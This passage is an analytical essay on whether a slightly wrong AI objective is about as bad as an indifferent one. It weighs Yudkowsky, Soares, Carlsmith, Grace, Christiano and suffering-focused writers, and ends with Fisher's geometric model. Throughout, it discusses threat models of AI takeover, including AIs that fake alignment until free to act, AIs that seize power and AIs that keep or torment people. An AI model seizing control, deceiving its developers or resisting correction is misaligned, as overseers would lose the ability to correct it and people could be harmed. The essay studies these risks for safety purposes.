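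The cliff and the dip also differ here. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI's objective still calls for as many minds as possible, so the highest-scoring future, unlike a random arrangement of matter, is full of minds. If most ways of building minds carelessly give them bad lives, that future's expected value is below zero. The Goodhart argument leads to the cliff only if the error also breaks the connection between the AI's objective and the existence of minds.

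### The 2025 version

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were relying less on close misses. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss whether alignment is all-or-nothing, in response to people who hope that AI will advance gradually enough for developers to correct it by trial and error. They agree that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. But they think that researchers can safely study only weak AIs, and that these will differ in many critical ways from the first AI that nobody can stop.

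They also object to inferring an AI's objective from its good behaviour. On another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI might act nice 95 percent of the time for many reasons, and that few of them would lead it to treat people well once it could reshape the world. For example, an AI might look humane because it has something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. With enough power, it might pursue its curiosity without being conscious and preserve a version of humanity edited to its own taste.

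The same page repeats the 2009 example of an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't find it plausible, because engineers who could give an AI every other good value would almost surely be able to keep it from acting until they had finished. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think anyone must list every human value and give it a weight. In principle, an AI could instead have the goal of doing what people mean, but they regard this as far beyond current training methods.

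In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't press the old fragility thesis because current technology is too poor to produce such a close miss. He expects training to get some parts of the objective roughly right in the situations it covers. Outside those situations, whatever best satisfies those parts may be very far from what the makers hoped for. For example, an AI that has learned to seek customers' approval might get the most approval from something that isn't a customer.

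In 2009 the claim was that an AI with a slightly wrong objective could produce an outcome about as bad as a universe full of paperclips. By 2025 the claim was mainly that developers wouldn't get close enough to the right objective for such a near miss to happen. These claims need different evidence, since better training methods would undermine the second without affecting the first.

### Fragility, reflection and takeover

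Carlsmith gives a careful statement of the thesis. If an AI's utility function is slightly wrong, the long-term future that scores highest on it will probably be worth almost nothing by the correct one. He then separates this from the larger argument for AI catastrophe, which has three premises:

1. AIs that developers build with anything like current methods will have motivations that aren't exactly right.
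2. What such an AI most wants is a world with almost no value to people.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.

Fragility supports only the second premise. Carlsmith is willing to grant it for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes and optimize for them extremely hard.

Fragility is also easy to confuse with a claim about reflection, the process of thinking through one's values and resolving the conflicts among them. Whether or not value is fragile, two minds that start out slightly different might or might not reach the same values through reflection. Small initial differences become disastrous when reflection fails to remove them and value is fragile. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, small differences in upbringing do no harm, even if any difference that remained would be ruinous. If it leaves everyone with slightly different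 values, people might still be quite content with each other's ideal futures.

Yudkowsky doubts that reflection would correct an AI. Carlsmith quotes him arguing that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar happens to a wrong utility function.

Carlsmith replies that the Goodhart argument would also apply to people, however slightly their values differ. By that logic, if two utilitarians agreed on everything except the exact definition of the best pleasure, each would fill the universe with a slightly different kind of bliss and regard the other's universe as worthless. A person whose values shifted a little after reading a book would be as bad as a paperclip maximizer by the standards of their earlier self. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer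 would.

Defenders of fragility can answer that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. This is plausible, but it gives up part of the cliff view by conceding that the size of a difference matters. If the argument doesn't apply to humans because their differences are small, it might not apply to an AI with a small enough error either.

We can learn little about whether value is fragile from evidence that AIs seek power. Carlsmith argues that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have a reason to take over, because leaving fallible, quarrelling humans in control would probably not produce the best outcome by its standards. And an AI whose ideal world would be worthless to us might never try to take over, if it expected to fail or had a strong enough aversion to what it would have to do.

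### Why a near miss would add little

On this view, most failures end in extinction as a side effect. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of horses, which have lost most of their economic use. Those that remain are here because some people like having them around. An AI would keep people for the same reason only if it liked having them more than whatever it could build from the same matter. Whether AIs might care that much is disputed, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book lacks evidence for its conclusion.

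Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that flourishing people aren't the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems. The same is true of tormented people. A world full of misery requires an objective that leads the AI to create or keep minds and give them terrible lives, so both a miserable world and a good one are narrow targets. If most errors miss both, a near miss will usually have the same result as a paperclip maximizer.

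This reasoning works well for objectives drawn at random from everything an AI could want, but less well when the AI's makers were aiming at human values, because their mistakes will be concentrated among objectives that mention people. Yudkowsky and Soares touch on this in a footnote to their page on whether AIs would care, where they say that if an AI picked up preferences from the concepts around it, without a bias toward those that people like, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

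Some of the imperfect kinds of caring that Yudkowsky and Soares list are cruel. In one, the AI builds a small world for people and satisfies all their apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance, which fill that world with pain. These cases are illustrations, not predictions, because Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI would care about people even this much. But they clearly don't think that every possible miss is worth exactly zero. Their view depends on cruel misses being rare, and if those rare misses are bad enough, an indifferent AI can still be better on average than one that cares imperfectly.

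### What the view depends on

The claim that even a small miss destroys nearly all value depends on value working more like a product than a sum, so that one factor near zero brings the total near zero. Fisher's geometric model and experiments on mutations are useful evidence about other systems whose parts must work together, but they can't show that human values are interdependent in the same way. Whether they are is partly an ethical question.

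The argument that small errors are about as bad as large ones also requires a strong optimizer. Carlsmith compares recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognizing one, but searching for the most catlike image exploits the errors in that idea. Theorems about objectives that omit something valued help show when optimization has this effect. The errors of real AI systems show whether training tends to produce such omissions.

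Finally, the argument assumes that nobody can correct the AI. Carlsmith disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this leaves more room for error than building an AI fit to run the universe. For example, an AI might value "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty that still leads to honest behaviour in training. That AI may also be honest in the unfamiliar situations where it matters. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value, but no similar arguments that a slight error in an AI's reasons for accepting correction would probably lead to catastrophe.

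Yudkowsky and Soares agree that building an AI that accepts correction is the better goal for now, but they expect attempts to fail. A Lawfare review of their book treats three questions as open: how hard alignment is, how likely a misaligned AI would be to defeat humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful about correction, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on an AI to turn down power if it is smarter than people and has strange motives.

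## The case that a near miss is usually better

Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value each remove boredom, contact with reality or consciousness entirely. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says she thinks this is an odd test of fragility. The examples show, she writes, that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They imply little about the smaller changes she expects from an AI that learned its values from a great deal of data.

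### Faces and values

Grace compares values with faces. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, human faces are fragile too, because a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but almost none of the faces Grace saw on a website of computer-generated portraits had anything blatantly wrong with them. She printed eight without picking out the best, and mentions one exception she once saw, a face made of neon green goo. In her view, leaving out boredom is the sort of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it is now.

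Soares replied that he would be impressed once the image a system rates as most facelike looked human. Image generators produce typical faces, whereas a powerful AI would search for the future that scores highest on its objective. Grace's defenders answer that her point was that systems learning something complicated from data don't usually leave out a major part of it. That narrower point seems right, and it makes Yudkowsky's omissions less likely, but it doesn't show that a learned objective would still lead to good outcomes if an AI searched hard for its maximum.

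John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that learning values is like learning faces or trees. He accepts that a vision system with rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. But people disagree more about values than about what a tree is. The concept of a tree also helps a system predict what a camera will see next, while a system could in principle predict the world without treating anything in it as having values. A person's values also include what they would choose in situations that never arise, so no record of behaviour covers them fully.

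Wentworth's point about prediction is weaker for AIs that learn from human writing, because it is hard to predict what people will write without some grasp of what they want. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also objected that Wentworth conflated two questions, since an AI may have learned the right concept even if developers can't verify that it has.

### How close is close enough?

Grace's other main argument is that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, Grace argues, the future should be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other human.

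Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and the ones its makers intended *d*, and asks what would make it large. An AI trained on a finite number of examples will learn the intended values imperfectly, but more data makes *d* smaller. Training might also accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share its makers' values until it is free to act, in which case *d* could be almost any size. Grace finds it plausible that *d* would be very small if developers avoid this second failure. A system that hid unrelated goals wouldn't be a near miss, so the second failure affects how often near misses happen more than how bad they are.

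AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* casts doubt on whether values within the human range are safe. It compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They share human brains, styles of thought and even blogging communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Grace would reply that people who fear such an outcome have a problem with other humans as well as with AI. That is fair, but it makes her standard low, since an AI could meet it and still create a future that most people would hate.

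Grace also says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly more than it should relative to joy. That error alone probably wouldn't be a disaster, but the AI that gives joy and variety weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and adds them when it should multiply them, might be one. Grace herself suggests another possible disaster, an AI that sees how little people do to change the world, concludes that they like it as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it.

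### Sensitive to what?

Alex Turner, who also works on alignment, thinks that much of the argument over Grace's view is confused because fragility is a measure of sensitivity. It has no definite value until someone specifies what is being changed, how it is changed, and what process then leads from the changed system to a future. Two people who agree completely about how far the AIs' objectives are from the right ones could still disagree about whether value is fragile. One might call it fragile because they expect a single AI to take over suddenly and maximize its objective, while the other might deny it because they expect many partly aligned AIs, held in check by laws and incentives.

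How an AI learns its objective and acts on it can matter as much as the error in the objective. Turner gives the example of a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from its better options (say, the top 1 percent) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, as a maximizer does. A quantilizer and a maximizer with the same flawed objective may produce very different worlds. Making a small change to the data an AI learns from is also different from making a small change to a finished utility function.

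For one kind of perturbation, a short proof settles the question. Let V be the intended utility function and U the AI's, and suppose they differ by no more than ε for every possible outcome. Call the best outcome by the intended standard x\*, and the one the AI chooses x′. Then

V(x′) ≥ U(x′) − ε ≥ U(x\*) − ε ≥ V(x\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because U and V are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest U. An error of at most 0.01 therefore causes a loss of at most 0.02, however hard the AI optimizes. Turner cites the equivalent result for an AI that collects rewards over time, which loses at most 2ε per time step.

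This slope holds only for errors that are small in every situation. An objective that leaves out variety doesn't qualify, because it gives its highest score to a world of endlessly repeated bliss that people would consider nearly worthless. Such an error can be tiny in every situation people have encountered and enormous in a new one, so good behaviour in familiar conditions can't establish that the error is small everywhere.

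Wentworth sketched another way to get a gradual curve. Near the best possible world, value falls roughly with the square of the distance from it:

loss ≈ ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … )

Each δ is how far the actual world differs from the best one in some respect, and each λ is how much people care about that respect. An AI that lands half as far from the best world does a quarter of the damage, and differences people barely care about do almost no damage. Fisher's geometric model gives a similarly gradual curve for organisms close to their best form. Wentworth says his sketch has a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that it applies only near the best world, and a small error in an objective can send an optimizer far from it, as the 0.51 and 0.49 example shows.

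Grace argues that people could correct misaligned AIs over time. The world already contains companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from broad human values, along with laws and social pressures that push them back into line. If AI's influence grows gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct AIs faster than AIs gain control. Correction might eventually stop and leave some errors in place for good, but by then the errors may be small. Grace suspects that we might still recognize the result as a wondrous utopia, just not the best one people could design given thousands of years to think. Her critics point out that laws and social pressures work partly because no company or government today is stronger than all the others combined.

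### A billionth of the sunlight

Grace's arguments are about AIs with nearly human values. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argues that an AI with mostly alien values might still let people survive and even live well, as long as it cared slightly about people.

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because industrializing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Because the AI would gain so little by killing people, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it spared them. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year,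 and that people would collectively spend far more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in or treating fictional characters well.

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share. Soares's post suggests that an AI might kill people for a separate reason, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival to it. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and still use much less than a trillionth of its resources.

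Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care about humans at all is that humans care about weaker creatures. We are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks we spend well over a millionth of our resources on what weaker creatures want, although we didn't evolve for that purpose. A very small amount of kindness takes so few resources that selection would hardly remove it, and a mind with many messy preferences could come to include some in many ways. AIs also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for being kind, or at least for seeming so.

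Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history and psychology that made people kind, and concluded that the combination is unlikely to recur. Christiano argues instead that if ten unrelated accidents each made humans kinder, kindness must be fairly easy to produce, and other minds will have accidents of their own.

He thinks AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and he considers war among AIs the most likely cause. A delay of a few days would barely affect AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war, and an AI with only a slight concern for people might not accept that risk for their sake. Another commenter first estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after taking over, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 percent.

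Whether slight concern is enough also depends on its mathematical form. Imagine an AI that divides one unit of resources between people, who get r, and paperclips, which get the rest. It gives people a weight k of one billionth. If its objective is

k × r + (1 − k) × (1 − r)

people get nothing, because every scrap of matter adds more to the total as paperclips. If returns diminish, so that the first scrap matters much more than the last, the objective might instead be

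k × log(r) + (1 − k) × log(1 − r)

This is highest when r equals k, so people get their billionth. Christiano measures kindness by the share of resources an AI would spend on it, which assumes something like the second form. Many human preferences work this way, but nobody knows whether an AI's would.

An AI that spends a billionth of its resources on people is almost as far from the intended objective as an AI that is indifferent to them. If Christiano is right, the outcome starts to improve as soon as an AI has any concern of the right kind. How much it improves depends on what one values. For someone who thinks that twice the resources can hold twice the value, a billionth of the universe is worth a billionth of the ideal, which is almost nothing. For someone who cares mainly about the people alive today, it might be worth nearly as much as the ideal. Soares leans toward the first view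 and says that whether humanity survives in some small corner "doesn't much matter" compared with the fate of everything else. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

### Concern of the wrong kind

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that an AI would care slightly about people. They distinguish an AI that has all human values at a very low weight from one that has only some of them, or distorted versions. Christiano's billionth would help people in the first case, but they think training is much more likely to produce the second.

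Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one preference among billions. They expect the others to interfere with it. Many people want to preserve nature, for instance, but if they had the power, they would probably at least anaesthetize the animals that insect larvae eat alive. An AI might similarly want to preserve people, but with improvements. "Getting what they want" also has many possible meanings, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe what some of them could lead to. The last column of the table compares each result with a world in which an indifferent AI has killed everyone.

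| What the AI does out of slight concern | What happens to people | Compared with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | They die as soon as someone wishes for it | About the same |
| Counts nearly all animals equally as "people" | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get the paradise | About the same for humans |
| Applies the values of the 2020s forever | They live under rules they have long outgrown | Probably better |
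| Steers human development toward its own tastes | They slowly become something twisted | Better or worse |
| Copies everyone into a simulation and leaves them alone | The first to master the simulation rule it until the stars die | Possibly far worse |

The first two cases support the view that nearly all misses are equally bad, since the AI's concern doesn't keep people alive. The simulation supports the view that a near miss can be worse than indifference, because it keeps people alive, perhaps for billions of years, with no protection from whoever rules them. The third case supports Christiano's view. Living by the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years would be a great loss compared with what people might have become, but few would prefer extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer all these cases as illustrations, and mostly expect that an AI wouldn't acquire such a preference,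 or would lose it once it began to reflect on its values and modify itself.

Soares and Christiano debated the same problem. Soares said that if humans met a young alien species, they would be tempted to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted, and might change them into something the aliens would never have chosen. Christiano replied that when most people see that someone hates their help, they try helping in a different way. An AI could do the same without a perfect theory of human values, because avoiding something people consider as bad as murder requires much less than that.

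The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them. He now gave this outcome a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. That is a partial concession to Christiano about survival, but if the warped lives were bad enough, shifting probability from extinction to this outcome would make misaligned AI worse on average.

Christiano cites the fact that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but as one participant in the debate pointed out, they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Human kindness does little for a caged chicken because other human preferences about chickens are much stronger. Likewise, an AI's slight concern for people would protect them only if the AI had no stronger preference that gave it a reason to keep them in bad conditions.

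## How bad an indifferent AI would be, and on which ethics

The comparison so far has given the indifferent AI's outcome a value of zero and mostly assumed an empty world, where people die and nothing that can feel replaces them. But an AI can cause suffering without wanting to. If an AI that makes paperclips would create huge numbers of miserable minds in the process, near misses look better by comparison.

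### Suffering as a means

An indifferent AI does not aim to create minds, but they may be useful to it. According to Gloor, an uncontrolled AI might cause vast suffering through its workers, its simulations and its wars.

An AI whose goal is to turn planets into paperclips would have to mine, build, invent and explore, and it would probably hand much of this work to robots and smaller programs, some of which might be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that something like pain exists in a wide variety of animals. Pain may have evolved because it is the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. If so, an AI with no objection to suffering might build pain into its robots and programs for the same reason.

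They also explain why such workers might feel more pain than joy. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships for later. An AI that supplies everything its workers need might still find their fear very useful but have little reason to make them playful.

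This argument is weaker than it may look. A superintelligent AI could redesign minds from scratch, which evolution couldn't do. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", guided by differences in how good they feel without ever feeling bad. Nobody knows what suffering requires, and if it requires a particular kind of self-awareness, most worker programs may lack it.

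Simulations are the second source. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they behave, and then delete them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, calls this mind crime. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how common alien civilizations are, which would repeat the hunger and predation of Earth's history.

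Tomasik doubts that these simulations could be exact. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he notes that simulating a physical process precisely seems to take more matter and energy than the process itself. An AI with billions of planets could therefore fully simulate at most billions of others. It would more likely use rough simulations and add detail only where it mattered, and no one knows whether roughly simulated animals could suffer.

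The third source is conflict, which could occur within our own civilization as well as between AIs from different ones. Several AIs competing here could be worse than one in sole control. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in 2021, Gloor suggests that each would have to keep modelling its rivals under time pressure, and that this sort of task may favour sentience. Leighton and Veldran add that a misaligned AI might hurt living people to make them comply.

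An AI that cares about happiness could use the same means. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out workers that suffer rather than take the time to design happier ones. Gloor guesses that an AI willing to compromise with people who want less suffering could avoid most of it and give up no more than about 15 percent of the happiness, but an indifferent AI has no reason to sacrifice any of its goal to reduce suffering.

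Tomasik once estimated how much suffering different AIs would cause, using numbers he describes as made up. A typical rogue AI scored 210 in arbitrary units, and an AI with roughly human values scored 228.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | AI with roughly human values |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other subprograms | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that people would find crazy | 10 | – |
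| Simulations that people want for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3 |
| Finding a way to enlarge the physical universe | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228 |

The gap of 18 units means nothing, because every entry is a guess and nearly half of the rogue AI's total comes from one speculation about physics. The table's structure is still useful. Human values reduce some kinds of suffering and add others, such as the pain of conscious monsters in violent video games, so an AI with no interest in people doesn't necessarily cause more suffering than one that shares human values.

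### Making paperclips and guarding them

Gloor reasons that because the suffering is a side effect, its amount depends on how many resources the AI can spare from other uses for its tools.

A paperclip maximizer values each new paperclip as much as the last. The matter in a computer that runs simulations could be made into paperclips instead, so the AI will run another simulation only if it expects to gain more paperclips than it loses. At some point it will no longer expect a net gain, and it will turn the computer into paperclips.

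Gloor contrasts this with a "paperclip protector", an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. This AI cares only that one particular paperclip survives. Keeping a paperclip in a vault takes almost no resources, so the AI can use the rest of the galaxy to make the vault safer. It can simulate every kind of alien that might attack, study physics for unknown dangers, and build fleets of guards. Each of these slightly improves the paperclip's chances of survival, and the AI has no other use for its resources. Its goal sounds much more modest but could therefore lead to far more suffering.

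The same reasoning applies to an AI whose only goal is to keep its reward signal at the maximum. Gloor thought in 2016 that AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, might be especially likely to develop this goal. Such an AI could still colonize other galaxies to protect its signal.

Gloor himself gives one reason for doubt. A protector wants so little that it would be easy to bargain with, and it might let a maximizer have most of the galaxy in return for help guarding its paperclip. Also, opportunity cost limits how many minds a maximizer keeps but doesn't improve their lives. A maximizer in a hurry would use whichever workers needed the fewest resources, however much they suffered.

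Tomasik's description of a finished paperclip factory supports Gloor's point about maximizers. Setting up factories on unfamiliar planets takes intelligence, but running them may not. He imagines a few intelligent robots overseeing a fixed process with few accidents, no predators and no hunger, while the AI devotes perhaps a few planets' worth of computers to science and defence. Paperclips also last a long time, whereas an experience lasts only as long as something keeps computing it, so an AI that values experiences, even slightly wrong ones, has to keep minds running for as long as it can.

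### Why a near miss might contain less suffering

In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik gives two reasons to doubt that near misses cause the most suffering. The first is that an AI that misunderstands happiness can still understand agony. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds fills space with disturbed minds, but it may have learned enough of human values to avoid creating anyone who is tortured or eaten alive. A paperclip AI would run simulations containing these things if they were useful to it.

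Whether this is enough to reverse the ranking depends on two quantities. Suppose the near-miss AI spends all its resources on botched minds, and call the intensity of their suffering 1. The paperclip AI spends a fraction f of the same resources on minds that suffer with intensity s. If a unit of resources supports equally many minds in both worlds, the paperclip world contains more suffering when

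f × s > 1

If the paperclip AI spends 1 percent of its resources on minds, those minds must suffer more than 100 times as intensely as the botched ones for it to cause more suffering. Being eaten alive might be 100 times as bad as depression, but few simulated animals would be in that state at any moment. If the AI spends only a millionth of its resources on minds, they must suffer more than a million times as intensely, which is hard to believe. A paperclip protector could spend nearly everything on its tools, so its minds would need to be only slightly worse off than the botched ones. Tomasik's first reason is therefore much stronger against protectors than against maximizers.

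His second reason is that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and so create much less of it. For example, an AI told to make happy minds might fill the universe with simple programs that display smiling faces. This would be a terrible waste, but nobody would suffer. Tomasik is comparing this with a well-aligned AI, which might create enormous numbers of real minds, some of them unhappy. The misunderstanding only reduces the suffering from a near miss to about the level expected from a paperclip AI.

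An AI might also make the opposite mistake, failing to recognize that insect-like digital minds can suffer and so creating them freely. In his later essay, Gloor points out that an indifferent AI wouldn't care about those minds either, but that an AI with human values has more reasons to create them, such as running simulations of nature for their beauty.

Gloor judges there that the vast majority of flawed attempts to give an AI human values would probably lead to no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI, but that a few would be exceptionally bad. He also expects the typical unaligned future to contain a great deal of happiness as well as suffering, because so much purposeful activity would be going on. If he is right, an ordinary near miss is no worse than an indifferent AI, and the case for the dip depends on the few exceptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to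 reducing s-risks* likewise rates the worst of these risks as much less likely than human extinction.

### Three ethical scales

People who agree on what each AI would do may still rank the results differently. Classical utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, while negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses "person-affecting" for a view that focuses on the interests of people who already exist.

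Consider three outcomes for the eight billion people now alive:

- *Extinction.* Everyone dies painlessly and no minds remain.
- *Mildly unhappy minds.* People live on with lives worth +0.5 each, and the AI creates ten trillion new minds. Each has 0.4 units of happiness and 0.5 of suffering, for a total of −0.1.
- *Sign-flipped world.* The AI torments the eight billion and ten trillion others, and each life is worth −100.

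The numbers are invented, and they count only what happens after the AI takes over.

| Outcome | Classical utilitarianism | Negative utilitarianism | Only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly unhappy minds | about −1 trillion | about −5 trillion | +4 billion |
| Sign-flipped world | about −1,000 trillion | about −1,000 trillion | −800 billion |

Although extinction scores zero, it would be an enormous loss on the first and third scales, because a good future would score far above zero on both. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) also uses extinction as a reference point. It defines the best future as more than twice as good as another if an even gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

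All three views put the sign-flipped world last, well below extinction. Ranking it there doesn't require an unusual concern with suffering, since many people think some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which most said that even being incontinent, needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The agreement depends on the AI keeping people alive. If it killed them and tormented only new minds, someone who gave those minds no weight would rank the result equal to extinction.

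Both classical and negative utilitarians prefer extinction to the mildly unhappy world, while someone who counts only people now alive prefers that world to extinction. But a small disagreement about how bad it is to live with a botched mind can reverse the classical ranking. If each new mind has 0.6 units of happiness instead of 0.4, the classical score rises to about +1 trillion, well above the score for extinction, while the negative score stays the same.

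The third column is also less stable than it looks, because few people care *only* about those now alive. Many think there is no duty to create happy people but that it is wrong to create miserable ones. Sotala and Gloor describe a view of this kind as favouring "making people happy, not happy people". Anyone who holds it would count the ten trillion unhappy minds, whose −1 trillion outweighs the +4 billion. Even a tiny concern for new minds could have the same effect. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them, and at a trillionth of the normal weight they would count as much as ten trillion people.

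The first row assumes that an indifferent AI leaves an empty world. If it instead ran 100 trillion workers with the same inner lives as the botched minds, its world would score −10 trillion on the classical scale and −50 trillion on the negative one. Both kinds of utilitarian would then prefer the mildly unhappy near miss. If the workers were happy, a classical utilitarian might welcome the AI's takeover. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians at AI companies, warns that some of these utilitarians might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs.

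Near misses can also matter a great deal to someone who thinks only of people now alive. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The model treats every failure as a quick death. Suppose instead that 1 percent of failures keep people alive for 1,400 years, and that each of those years is 100 times as bad as a good year is good. The condition becomes

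(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 0.01 × 100 × 1,400 > 40

and the highest acceptable risk of failure drops to about 49 percent.

The ethical view built into an AI's objective also affects how bad a near miss would be. Tomasik notes that giving an AI negative utilitarian values instead of classical utilitarian ones would make no difference after a sign flip, because both views have the same worst outcome. It would help in MisconfiguredMinds, since a negative utilitarian AI wouldn't try to fill space with happy minds. An AI that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be safer under a sign flip, because it would only prevent happiness. But without a flip, it would still try to create as many happy minds as possible, and if it botched them, it would ignore their suffering.

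## Fisher's geometric model: the cost of a small random change

The arguments about near misses so far rely on imagined AIs and invented numbers, but biologists have a simple model of what a small error does to something that already works well. Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930, compared an organism to a microscope that is almost in focus. A slight random turn of one knob is about as likely to sharpen the image as to blur it, while a large one will almost certainly blur it. The more knobs there are, the harder it is to improve the image by chance.

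Nobody seems to have published an application of Fisher's model to near misses in AI, so the one here is new and no specialist has checked it. The closest published argument is in *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short note that calls for mathematical work on the question. It points out that if an objective is something like a smooth bowl, a small change to it moves the best outcome only slightly, unless the change flips its sign. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies evolutionary theory to AI objectives, but it examines how selection shapes an agent's choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule, not how much is lost when an objective is some distance from the best one.

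### Distance from the best form

Fisher's model describes an organism by n traits, such as body size and beak depth. Each trait has a best value, and a number z records how far the organism is from it. An organism is then a point in a space with n dimensions, and the best possible organism is the point where every z is zero. Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared distance between the two:

|z|² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

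Fisher's argument needed only the assumption that fitness falls as this distance grows. Later biologists gave the fall an exact form, often a bell curve:

w = exp(−|z|²/2)

Fitness, w, is 1 at the best point, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and about four in a million at distance 5. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes another constant that sets the width of the peak, but it equals 1 in suitable units.

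The formula is equivalent to a product with one factor for each trait, exp(−z₁²/2) × exp(−z₂²/2) and so on. If any factor is close to zero, so is the organism's fitness, however good its other traits are. People who think value is fragile usually have this kind of dependence in mind, so the model isn't biased against their view in this respect.

### A small error in every trait

Suppose an organism starts at the best point and every trait then picks up an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, so s is their typical size. The average of each z² is s², the average squared distance is n × s², and so

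average of ln w = −n × s²/2

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses an equivalent result, in which a random step of length m lowers a trait's performance by m²/2 on average.

For an organism with 100 traits, the formula gives these typical values:

| Size of error in each trait (s) | Cost in log fitness (n × s²/2) | Fitness left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.88 |
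| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.000004 |

An error of 0.05 in every trait reduces the organism's fitness by about 12 percent, but errors ten times as large reduce it to almost zero. The drop in log fitness grows with the square of the error, like the loss in Wentworth's sketch of a gradual curve for AI.

The model can also represent both sides of the argument between Yudkowsky and Grace. An organism is at distance 5 if each of its 100 traits is off by 0.5, or if one trait is off by 5 and the other 99 are perfect, and its fitness is the same in both cases. Yudkowsky's examples, which remove boredom or consciousness entirely, resemble the single large error. Grace expects small errors spread over many values, which do little harm if they are small enough.

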